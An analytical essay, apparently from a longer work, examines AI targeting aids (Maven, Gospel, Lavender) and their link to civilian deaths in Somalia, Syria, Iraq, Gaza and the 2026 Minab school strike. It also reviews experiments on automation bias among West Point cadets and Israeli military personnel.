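Maven's algorithms reached the American base at Baledogle in Somalia in December 2017. Civilian harm increased afterwards, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept, found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI makes strikes safer, but it is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the rules for strikes had changed earlier in 2017.

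President Trump had declared southern Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the limits on strikes. Strikes surged from April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 in roughly the first three months of 2019. Maven also could not have contributed to any strike while the operators had it disconnected.

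Figures from Airwars, reported in Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*, show how the number of operations affects the total:

| | Under Bush and Obama | Trump's first term |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes and ground operations | 67 | 276 |
| Alleged civilian deaths | 59–157 | 134–174 |
| Alleged deaths per operation | 0.9–2.3 | 0.5–0.6 |

The last row is calculated by simple division. By these figures, each operation killed fewer civilians on average under Trump, but more civilians died each year because there were many more operations. The table cannot isolate Maven's effect because it groups the figures by president, and Maven arrived almost a year into Trump's term.

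The counts are uncertain. In March 2019 the Africa command rejected Amnesty International's findings of civilian deaths, arguing that the armed group al-Shabaab used doctored footage and coerced witnesses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). The next month the command admitted that a strike in April 2018 had killed two civilians, and blamed a reporting error for the omission. A later tally, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007, fewer than the combined total for the two periods in the table. Much evidently depends on which allegations a tally includes.

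### Two strikes in Syria and Iraq

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the strike killed two farm labourers and that a third man, Barakat, lost his right arm. The three had been driving home from an olive press. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

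Maven's part in the Barisha strike became public only with Manson's book in 2026. The attack would probably not have happened without the software, because only Maven had detected the vehicle. That detection was correct. The fatal mistake was to treat the three labourers inside as a threat, and there is no public evidence that Maven classified them as one. As with the man Maven detected in the bushes in Somalia, a person still had to work out who they were.

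The Iraqi case is less clear. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike, on a parked car, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find the targets and that people had checked its suggestions.

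The military acknowledged the harm in stages. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* describes a late 2024 report that called two civilian deaths "more likely than not" and a July 2025 report that confirmed one death. Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence between the two reports. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that it had been used in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

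Both answers can be true if nobody kept a record. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and reports that investigators have not examined the technology used to choose targets, so the lack of any indication of AI is weak evidence that people chose the target unaided. Even if Maven did find the car, the car may have been a correct military target. In that case, the error was in estimating who was standing beside it.

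Without such records, the military cannot work out how often Maven's suggestions are wrong or how often its reviewers catch the mistakes. Keeping them looks feasible, since by 2025 Whitworth's agency had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI.

Strikes planned without AI also kill civilians. An American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul. One member of the Maven team later claimed that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Better image analysis might have revealed the civilians, but nobody has tested his claim on that footage.

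### Gaza: Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military set up a division in 2019 to find targets faster, and in December 2022 its chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said the military was identifying as many targets in a month as it once had in a year. After Hamas and other militants attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing more than 1,100 people, Israeli forces struck 15,000 targets in 35 days by their own count, or more than 400 a day.

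Three systems reportedly contributed to targeting in Gaza. Gospel suggested buildings to attack, Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and a tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" registered when someone on its list entered his home. Yuval Abraham, the journalist who revealed Lavender, told Democracy Now! that the tracking system helped the military attack people at night, when they were at home with their families. The tracking system took its names from the other systems, so finding a man at home did not confirm that he was a militant.

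Abraham relied mainly on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. In their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, then scored each of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed wing. Before the war, analysts had investigated each human target, confirming his senior rank and where he lived. For the first two weeks of the war, they checked samples of Lavender's list. When a sample proved 90% accurate, the army let officers adopt the list without examining the underlying intelligence.

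Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) excerpts the best-known passage, in which an officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm the target was a man. According to a post from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, Lavender had recommended at least 37,000 people as targets after six weeks.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. In June 2024 it said that Gospel and Lavender are "merely tools" that analysts use to cross-reference existing intelligence, and that human analysts always identify the targets. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) argues that the two sides largely agree that the software compiles a collection of people of interest without much human involvement.

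The disagreement is over how officers used that collection. Analysts can end up using a database designed to help them as a list of targets if their superiors stop requiring them to investigate further. The officers had first-hand knowledge but remain anonymous. The military has an interest in defending its conduct, and no outside body has published an examination of the military records that could settle the question.

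### What the claimed figures imply

The reported numbers can go into the formula for wrong actions, N × e × (1 − d), where d is the share of errors that people catch:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 wrong entries before any check

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours of review

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At an hour per name, the review would have taken 37,000 hours, or roughly 100 analysts working nine hours a day for six weeks. An army at war might reasonably have needed those analysts elsewhere, but the 20-second review was a staffing choice as well as a result of the software's speed.

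The figure of 3,700 is correct only if the 10% is the share of listed people who were not militants, which is the sense in which Common Dreams quotes Abraham. The sample must also have been representative of the whole list, and the analysts must have judged the people in it correctly. If they had checked 300 names at random and found 30 errors, sampling error alone would leave the true rate anywhere between about 7% and 14%, or 2,600 to 5,100 people. Even that range would be unreliable if the army changed the rule for inclusion after the check.

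The 3,700 are wrongly listed names, and the number of people wrongly attacked could be much smaller, because Israel may not have attacked everyone on the list and reviewers may have caught some mistakes. If they caught half, 1,850 wrong entries would remain. Checking only that the target is male can catch only the women Lavender had marked, so d would be close to zero for wrongly marked men. If the military's account is correct and analysts compared each name with independent intelligence, d could be high. The 206-hour estimate is right only if every name received exactly one 20-second review, but the officer was describing the check before a bombing, and some names may never have reached that stage.

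A 10% error rate can also look very small if the errors are divided by a larger population. 3,700 errors would be about one for every 600 inhabitants who were not militants. That figure is a poor guide to how reliable the list was, just as SAVE's 99.99% accuracy was a poor guide to how reliable its flags were in Texas.

### The threshold that commanders accepted

The officers' account only partly fits automation bias. Some outputs were wrong, and the raw intelligence probably contained contrary evidence. But according to Common Dreams, the officers knew about the 10% error rate and accepted it. One argued that investigating a suspected junior militant was not worth the time, and that "you're willing to take the margin of error". Someone who proceeds despite knowing the error rate is deciding how many misidentified people he is prepared to attack, rather than overestimating the machine. That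 decision would be just as grave if human informants had supplied the list.

Reviewers who had 20 seconds to check a target may well have trusted Lavender too much, though one told Abraham he had "zero added-value as a human", which suggests he knew the check was meaningless. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* names automation bias and pressure on staff among the probable reasons for such hurried reviews. It considers human involvement most important earlier, when someone decides how certain an identification must be to justify a strike.

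Lavender, which scored people on a 100-point scale, reportedly produced 37,000 names, 10% of them wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that a stricter cut-off would have produced 10,000 names, 5% of them wrong. Loosening it would then have added 27,000 names, of which 3,200, or about 12%, were wrong. The error rate for the whole list is lower because it includes the safer names at the top. Florida made a similar choice in 2000 when it let surnames match on 80% of their letters to obtain more names.

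Later reporting emphasises such choices more than the software. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that officials significantly relaxed the criteria for whom the military could kill in their homes and accepted more civilian harm. The Washington Post reached a similar view after interviewing more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. In its article, which the NZ Herald republished, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment noted that Israel seemed to tolerate more civilian casualties than before, and that the systems' speed compounded the problem. A more sceptical reviewer could have removed some wrong names but not changed how many bystanders the rules allowed a strike to kill.

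### Too many lawful targets

Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law scholars, see a greater danger in the number of targets that software can correctly identify. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the law of war forbids some attacks and permits others, but never requires an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find more targets, a limit that software removes.

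In his example, a human team finds 100 legitimate targets a year, while a system produces 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. The law tests the proportionality of each strike separately, weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. If every strike passed that test and killed one civilian on average, attacking all the targets would raise civilian deaths from 100 to about 18,000 a year, even though nobody had misjudged any of the system's outputs.

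The claimed Lavender figures imply nine correct names on the list for every wrong one. If each strike killed one bystander on average, the bystanders killed beside correctly identified militants would outnumber the misidentified men by nine to one. Eliminating every false identification would therefore still leave most of the bystander deaths.

In October 2023, an Israeli colonel said that AI had for the first time let the military assemble new targets faster than it could attack them, so finding targets no longer limited the pace of the bombing. Aircraft, ammunition and commanders' priorities still did, which is why a longer target list does not automatically lead to an equal increase in strikes.

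Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the proportionality rule for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that states would struggle to agree on what counts as high value, and that a fixed limit might encourage defenders to place more of their forces among civilians. A state could also evade the rule by denying that software had contributed to a strike. The American answers about al-Rawi's death suggest that outsiders would find such a denial hard to disprove.

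Shereshevsky is sceptical of claims about automation bias in targeting, partly because an experiment he helped run found no such bias. But he acknowledges that the volume argument is itself theoretical. The two dangers can also occur together, because a longer list contains more wrong targets and leaves the same staff less time to check each one.

He also leaves open whether Israel would have destroyed much less of Gaza without these systems. Israel had strong motives for a large campaign, and it relaxed its limits on civilian harm at about the same time as it began relying more heavily on the software. As in Somalia, the policy change makes it difficult to say how many of the additional deaths the technology caused.

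## 2022–2026: Experiments on how soldiers and civilians use AI advice

In one experiment, when an AI wrongly identified an aircraft, young civilians changed their answer to match it about twice as often as cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In another, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from human officers. Both results count against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever an AI proposes, although neither experiment reproduced the conditions of reviewing hundreds of targets in a day.

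### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to compare each aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

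Participants began with five untimed practice rounds and learned immediately after each answer whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had either ten or seven seconds for each answer, and parts of the aircraft were hidden. They could still see enough to work out the answer in the first five, but in the last five one of the three features was completely hidden, so they could not fully check the answer.

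After most answers, participants received a suggestion and could change their minds. The experimenters varied three things at random:

| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Source of the suggestion | An AI algorithm or a human analyst |
| Description of the source | Extensively tested and trained, or still in testing and training |
| Correctness | Right or wrong |

These make eight combinations. In a ninth, no suggestion arrived and the first answer stood.

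The main measure was how often people switched their answer after a suggestion, which they did about 23% of the time. The figure is easier to interpret once one knows how often they had a reason to switch. The suggestions were right about half the time, so if a is the chance that a person's first answer is right,

Pr(suggestion contradicts first answer) = a × ½ + (1 − a) × ½ = ½.

About half of the suggestions contradicted a person's first answer, regardless of skill, so people sided with the suggestion in at most about 46% of disagreements. The true share is lower if some people changed their first answer after a suggestion that agreed with it.

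Much of this reliance was probably reasonable. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart lose nothing by following someone else's answer. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

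Participants switched more often for a human analyst than for the AI when the source was described as well tested, but more often for the AI when the source was described as still in testing. Describing the AI as well tested made little difference, raising switching by less than two percentage points.

### Does knowing about AI help?

The survey's best-known result is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after receiving its advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured background with an index from 0 to 1 that combined familiarity with AI, factual knowledge of it and experience of using it. The estimated chance of switching was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% at the top.

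Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. They argue that people with no knowledge of AI distrust it, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge rely on it about as much as they should.

The curve is weaker evidence for that account than it appears, because it counts switches after both right and wrong advice. A fall in switching could mean that knowledgeable people rejected more bad advice, or that they rejected more good advice too. A more useful result comes from the people who had done poorly in practice. Of their switches between right and wrong answers, the share that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. In the terms of Guo and colleagues, those with more AI background were better at discrimination, the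 ability to tell good advice from bad.

The steep fall at the top of the curve is also partly an extrapolation. In the fitted model, a person's score on the index, x, changes the log-odds of switching by

1.289x − 1.547x².

This expression peaks at x = 0.42. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so relatively few were on the falling side of the curve. The model gives 16% only at x = 1, but nobody scored above 0.9, where it gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The survey therefore supports a modest rise and fall in switching, but it included too few experts to show how they behave.

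### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets did the same task. They came from a compulsory international relations course, where 45% of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey in return for a very small amount of course credit. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Lauren Kahn also co-wrote the 2024 study of Patriot and Aegis.

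Either result was plausible. Officers might rely on AI too much because they have to decide quickly, know their own limits and often lack technical training. But cadets might be less prone to this, because West Point teaches all of them about AI and military technology and they expect to use such systems in combat.

The researchers recorded automation bias when the AI's wrong suggestion contradicted a participant's first answer and the participant switched to it. They used only the five easier rounds, in which people could check the suggestion against the guide. The study gives two sets of rates:

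| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to a wrong AI answer | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of the trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share of trials with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The lower rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, appear to be calculated from all easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. About half of the advice was wrong. Dividing 20 by 258 gives 7.8%, and dividing 143 by 796 gives 18.0%, both close to the higher rates.

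The higher rates come from a statistical model that uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. These rates better measure how often wrong advice changed someone's mind. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though it is based on only 20 errors by cadets.

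Even the higher rates understate over-reliance in the strict sense, which requires a right first answer, because they include trials in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI and so could not switch to it. During practice, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, wrong advice contradicted a right answer in about 199 of the cadets' trials and 414 of the civilians', and cadets gave up their right answer in about 10% of those trials and civilians in about 35%. Time limits and hidden features probably made the cadets less accurate than during practice, which would push their figure above 10%.

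An army deciding whether to use such a system would also need to know the share of wrong suggestions that people end up accepting, including people who had already made the same mistake on their own. On the same assumption, this share would be about 31% for cadets (23% who were already wrong, plus 8% who switched) and 66% for civilians. In the formula for wrong actions, d, the share of errors that people catch, would then be about 69% for cadets, not the 96% that a reader might infer from the 3.9% figure.

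### The 45% "aversion" rate

The West Point study also reports algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. At face value, cadets rejected right advice eleven times as often as they accepted wrong advice, but the trial counts suggest a different explanation.

Four of the nine combinations involved AI advice, so across five easier rounds one would expect about

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 trials for cadets and 702 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 1,560 for civilians.

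The study's totals of 516 and 1,592 are consistent with counting all the trials with AI advice. If the researchers had kept only the trials in which the AI disagreed with the participant, as their description implies, the totals should be about half as large.

The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the study classes 229 of those (89%) as aversion. But if cadets' first answers were right about 77% of the time, they had already given the AI's answer in roughly 199 of the 258. That would leave only about 59 trials in which they could have rejected correct advice. In most of the 229 trials, therefore, the cadets probably agreed with the AI and sensibly kept their answer.

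Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in one's first answer. They still conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice. Neither conclusion follows if the counts include people who already agreed with the AI. The nearly equal rates could also hide a real difference, because cadets were right more often and so had fewer chances to reject correct advice.

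### Why the cadets did better

The cadets' lower rate of automation bias does not depend on the aversion figures, and it remained after the statistical adjustments. Its cause is much less certain. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI probably helped, but they add that the study cannot prove it. Defense One (2026), however, reported that cadets "can be trained" to be more appropriately sceptical. To test that claim, researchers would have to train some cadets while others waited for the training, which this study did not do.

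The two groups differed in many other ways. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap does not matter much because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI, and because the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they also attribute part of the cadets' greater AI background to tools that appeared in those years, which weakens their argument. The civilians came from nine countries, while the cadets were at an American academy, and the model does not adjust for year or country.

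Knowledge of AI does not clearly explain the cadets' advantage either. They scored 0.41 on the background index, compared with 0.25 for the civilians, but a higher score did not predict fewer errors in the model. However, the model tested only for a steady rise or fall in errors as scores increased, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey.

Skill at the task is at least as plausible an explanation. The cadets could usually tell the aircraft apart, whereas the civilians were close to guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their answers. Some civilians may also have clicked through the online survey without paying much attention, and random clicking would sometimes look like switching to wrong advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure ability only roughly.

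Cadets switched nearly twice as often when a source was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, and they treated AI and human advice about equally. Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a well-tested source is sensible when the description is accurate, but in the experiment both kinds of source were right about half the time. The result shows that cadets pay attention to what they are told about a system, but not that they would notice when a well-tested system began to fail, which was the problem facing Patriot crews in 2003.

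### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested people much closer to real targeting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. They built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

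The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description written before the results, describes an experiment in which participants would assess intelligence about a target in a simulated scenario. The intelligence would come from either AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer more to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or less because of its limits and doubts about who would answer for its mistakes.

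Shereshevsky reports that people approved strikes more readily when human officers had supplied the intelligence than when software had, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limits. He also criticizes legal scholars for often assuming automation bias in targeting without evidence and overlooking research on people's reluctance to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

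That objection is fair, but officers can approve fewer AI targets and still show automation bias as this field usually defines it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers see 100 targets from human analysts and 100 from software, and that 80 in each set are valid. If they approve 95 of the analysts' targets and 88 of the software's, they are more reluctant to accept the software's targets but have still approved at least eight wrong ones. If the files contained evidence against those eight, the officers would be relying too much on the AI, and even more so on people.

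The same numbers could reflect true algorithm aversion. If 95 of the software's targets were valid, officers who approved 88 must have rejected at least seven valid ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which targets are valid and how the two sources compare in accuracy. A difference in approval rates shows which source people prefer, but it cannot show which one they trust too much.

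According to the abstract, features that explain the AI's recommendation reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky goes further, writing that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the AI and human groups. The abstract's wording is safer, because a gap that is no longer detectable may still exist.

Making people more willing to approve AI targets is an improvement only if they also become better at choosing which ones to approve. An explanation can expose a mistake, such as when the software relied on an old address, but it can also make a wrong target more convincing. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Even a detailed explanation drawn from the system's own data does not verify the target.

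Opinion surveys also show that soldiers are wary of AI. In a survey described by the Modern War Institute at West Point, officers rated their trust in AI-enhanced weapons across nine randomly varied scenarios. They questioned the merits of working with machines in a hypothetical war against a major power. But the false-fire test with airline pilots in the 1990s showed that opinions are a weak guide to behaviour.

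The Israeli experiment also seems to conflict with officers' accounts of Lavender, in which reviewers approved names after about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those accounts were probably incorrect and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. But the accounts and the experiment could both be right, because an officer whose commander has already approved the list has much less freedom to act on doubts than a participant in a simulation, who can reject a target without having to explain it to a superior.

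### Stakes and the safer mistake

Higher stakes do not always make people more sceptical of machines. In the Israeli experiment, refusing a strike was the cautious choice, and participants became more wary of AI as the expected harm to civilians grew. In air defence, refusing to fire can get the crew killed, so accepting the software's classification was the cautious choice for the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. The aircraft survey had no cautious option, because "friend" and "enemy" were equally easy to click and mistakes harmed nobody.

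People may therefore lean towards whichever mistake seems less bad, which looks like trust or distrust of AI depending on what the AI has advised. An officer who distrusts the software holds fire when it recommends a strike, but could attack when it warns that civilians are present.

Kahn and colleagues argue that rejecting good advice can do just as much damage as following bad advice. They point out that people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which may be why rejecting good advice gets less scrutiny. Their argument is plausible when someone ignores a warning, but an officer who wrongly rejects a strike can often reconsider it the next day, while an officer who wrongly approves one cannot undo it.

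### Time and difficulty

People switched more often in the harder half of the aircraft survey, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an AI. Time pressure may not be the cause, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last. It is reasonable to rely more on advice when one cannot see the evidence, so the increase may not have been bias.

Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of time pressure and difficulty more clearly. They asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved performance overall, but the pathologists also abandoned initially correct estimates for wrong AI ones at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them more severe, as hurried pathologists relied more heavily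 on the bad advice.

People can move an estimate partway towards the AI's answer, but in the aircraft task they could only keep their answer or switch it. Experiments that count switches between two labels would therefore miss the effect that Rosbach and colleagues found. With only 28 participants, their study could also easily have missed a modest increase in the error rate. It is reasonable evidence that experts working with familiar material still make commission errors, but weak evidence that rushing does no harm.

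Expertise can also lead people to use advice too little. Radiologists in an American experiment gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own observations. The second error makes agreement look more convincing than it is, because the doctor and the software may have made the same mistake. A person can therefore undervalue a machine's advice in general and still be too reassured when it matches their own judgment.

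### The effort of disagreeing

Checking an aircraft against a guide takes a few seconds and changing the answer takes one click, but disagreeing with an AI at work often takes longer. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) studied this with 2,784 people who reviewed data labels suggested by an AI. Some participants only had to flag wrong suggestions, while others also had to correct them.

Participants who had to supply a correction when they rejected a suggestion engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Requiring anyone who rejects an output to provide the right one may sound careful, but it can make people less careful. The experiment also varied the quality of the AI's first three suggestions and whether participants earned money for good performance, but attitudes to AI predicted performance best. Sceptics caught errors more reliably than people who favoured automation.

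The participants were not soldiers, and a wrong annotation does little harm. But disagreeing with the AI probably takes more effort in targeting. An officer who doubts an identification may have to request another drone flight or search the raw intelligence, while approving the target takes no further work. The higher stakes give the officer a stronger reason to make that effort, but whether they do may depend on how many other files are waiting.

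### Ten decisions or hundreds

Each person in the aircraft experiments made ten real decisions, and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey. That is too short for boredom or habit to set in, whereas reviewers using a system like Maven may face hundreds of decisions in a shift.

The advice in these experiments was also wrong far more often than an army would tolerate, because rare errors are hard to study. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, a participant would need 400 trials, on average, to see four errors, and about 90% of participants would see none in ten trials. Making half of the advice wrong gives researchers enough errors to count, but it removes the long run of correct answers from which people learn to stop checking. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often people follow wrong advice in routine work with a good system, as Lyell and Coiera's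 findings on consistently accurate aids would suggest.

The experiments' error rates could also be too high. Real analysts know their equipment, can often ask a colleague and may remember a system's past mistakes. Petrov rejected a warning partly because of what he knew about how a war would begin, but a participant looking at an unfamiliar drawing of an aircraft has no such knowledge. There is no simple way to convert the figure of 8.3% of cadets' trials into an error rate for an operations room.

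### What the experiments left out

None of the main military experiments measured omission errors. In the aircraft survey, people who received no suggestion could not revise their answer, so the researchers could not tell whether they took the lack of a suggestion as reassurance. Researchers could easily test this by having one group search images with an AI that marks threats but misses some, while another group searches the same images unaided. Skitka's 1999 experiment with students made this comparison using gauges, and found a far larger effect on missed events than any of the recent studies found for wrong advice.

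There also seems to be no published experiment that follows experienced targeting officers through full shifts with hundreds of files, a known share of wrong targets and a commander who expects a certain number of approvals. Kahn and colleagues call for studies of non-commissioned officers, mid-career and senior officers, and other branches of the military, since West Point cadets are mostly in their early twenties and have not yet commanded anyone. They also suggest experiments with teams, which could test what happens when people are under standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Individual scepticism might make little difference under such orders.

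The lack of research on omission errors matters for systems like Maven, because an officer who doubts every recommended target may still assume that someone has checked a building that has no blue no-strike box.

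## February 2026: The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, and the American target database still listed it as part of the base. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated intelligence. This account comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg in September. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's article as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

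### From naval base to school

In 2013 the school and the base were still in one compound, according to satellite images described in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In December 2025, two months before the strike, a satellite photographed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the yard, according to *CNN*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 on the American network's investigation.

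An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. Bloomberg learned this in June from people familiar with the inquiry, and the Los Angeles Times published its report as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

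The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule and that Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing weaknesses in 2020. In the mid-2010s, some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used for the Minab strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, the football pitch and the painted walls were already there. Old imagery alone therefore does not explain the mistake. Either nobody looked closely at the image, or the description of the target came from an even older source.

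### Preparing the target list

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Before the attack, officers and analysts hurried to update their records on thousands of possible targets. According to CNN's sources, they began with mobile targets and those most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. They left fixed sites until later, and the bombing started before they had finished. Many records on the final list were more than ten years old, including the one for the base beside the school.

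That order made sense for protecting American forces and for finding things that move, but it didn't account for how many civilians might die because of a wrong record. A naval base doesn't move, so an old record of its location is probably still right, but part of the base may have since become a school.

Ten analysts could have made a rough check of 1,000 fixed sites in about one working day, spending five minutes on each with a public map and an internet search. Such a check would probably have found the school, which Reuters found after the strike even in Iranian business listings. A search that finds nothing would not prove that a site is free of civilians.

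The databases also contained warnings that particular records were years out of date and needed review. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's report that senior commanders set these warnings aside. Two of CNN's three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school. According to Antena 3, a flagged target could go onto the list only if a senior officer approved it. The warning could therefore be overridden, like one of Citigroup's soft blocks.

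Each override may have looked safe to the commander who made it, because most old records of military bases are probably still right. Suppose commanders approved 600 flagged records and each had a 99% chance of being correct. They should then have expected about six wrong sites on the list. If the errors were independent, the chance of having no wrong site at all would be

0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%.

American doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional step in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody has established publicly whether it asked for vetting. In July, Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, containing the complaint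 that the school had been on "lists of verified targets". If the lists carried that label, later reviewers could easily have assumed that the targets had already been checked. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked this target or discussed it with the Israeli military.

### Maven's part

Staff loaded the site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven along with other potential targets. It then "emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets", according to Bloomberg. It is unclear from this wording whether Maven recommended the site or a person did so after using Maven. In either case, lawyers and commanders were supposed to review the target afterwards.

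In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, which included judging how well each one served the operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes. The time saved was in compiling the lists, so it does not show that the military approved each strike in minutes.

Still, people who compile a list by hand have to look at what is on it. If ten people spend six hours on 1,000 targets, each target gets 3.6 minutes of one person's time. That is too little for a proper investigation but enough to notice that an image shows a football pitch. If the same ten people finish in six minutes, each target gets 3.6 seconds. Nobody had planned the slower method as a safeguard, but it gave staff a chance to catch mistakes. The faster method largely removed that chance.

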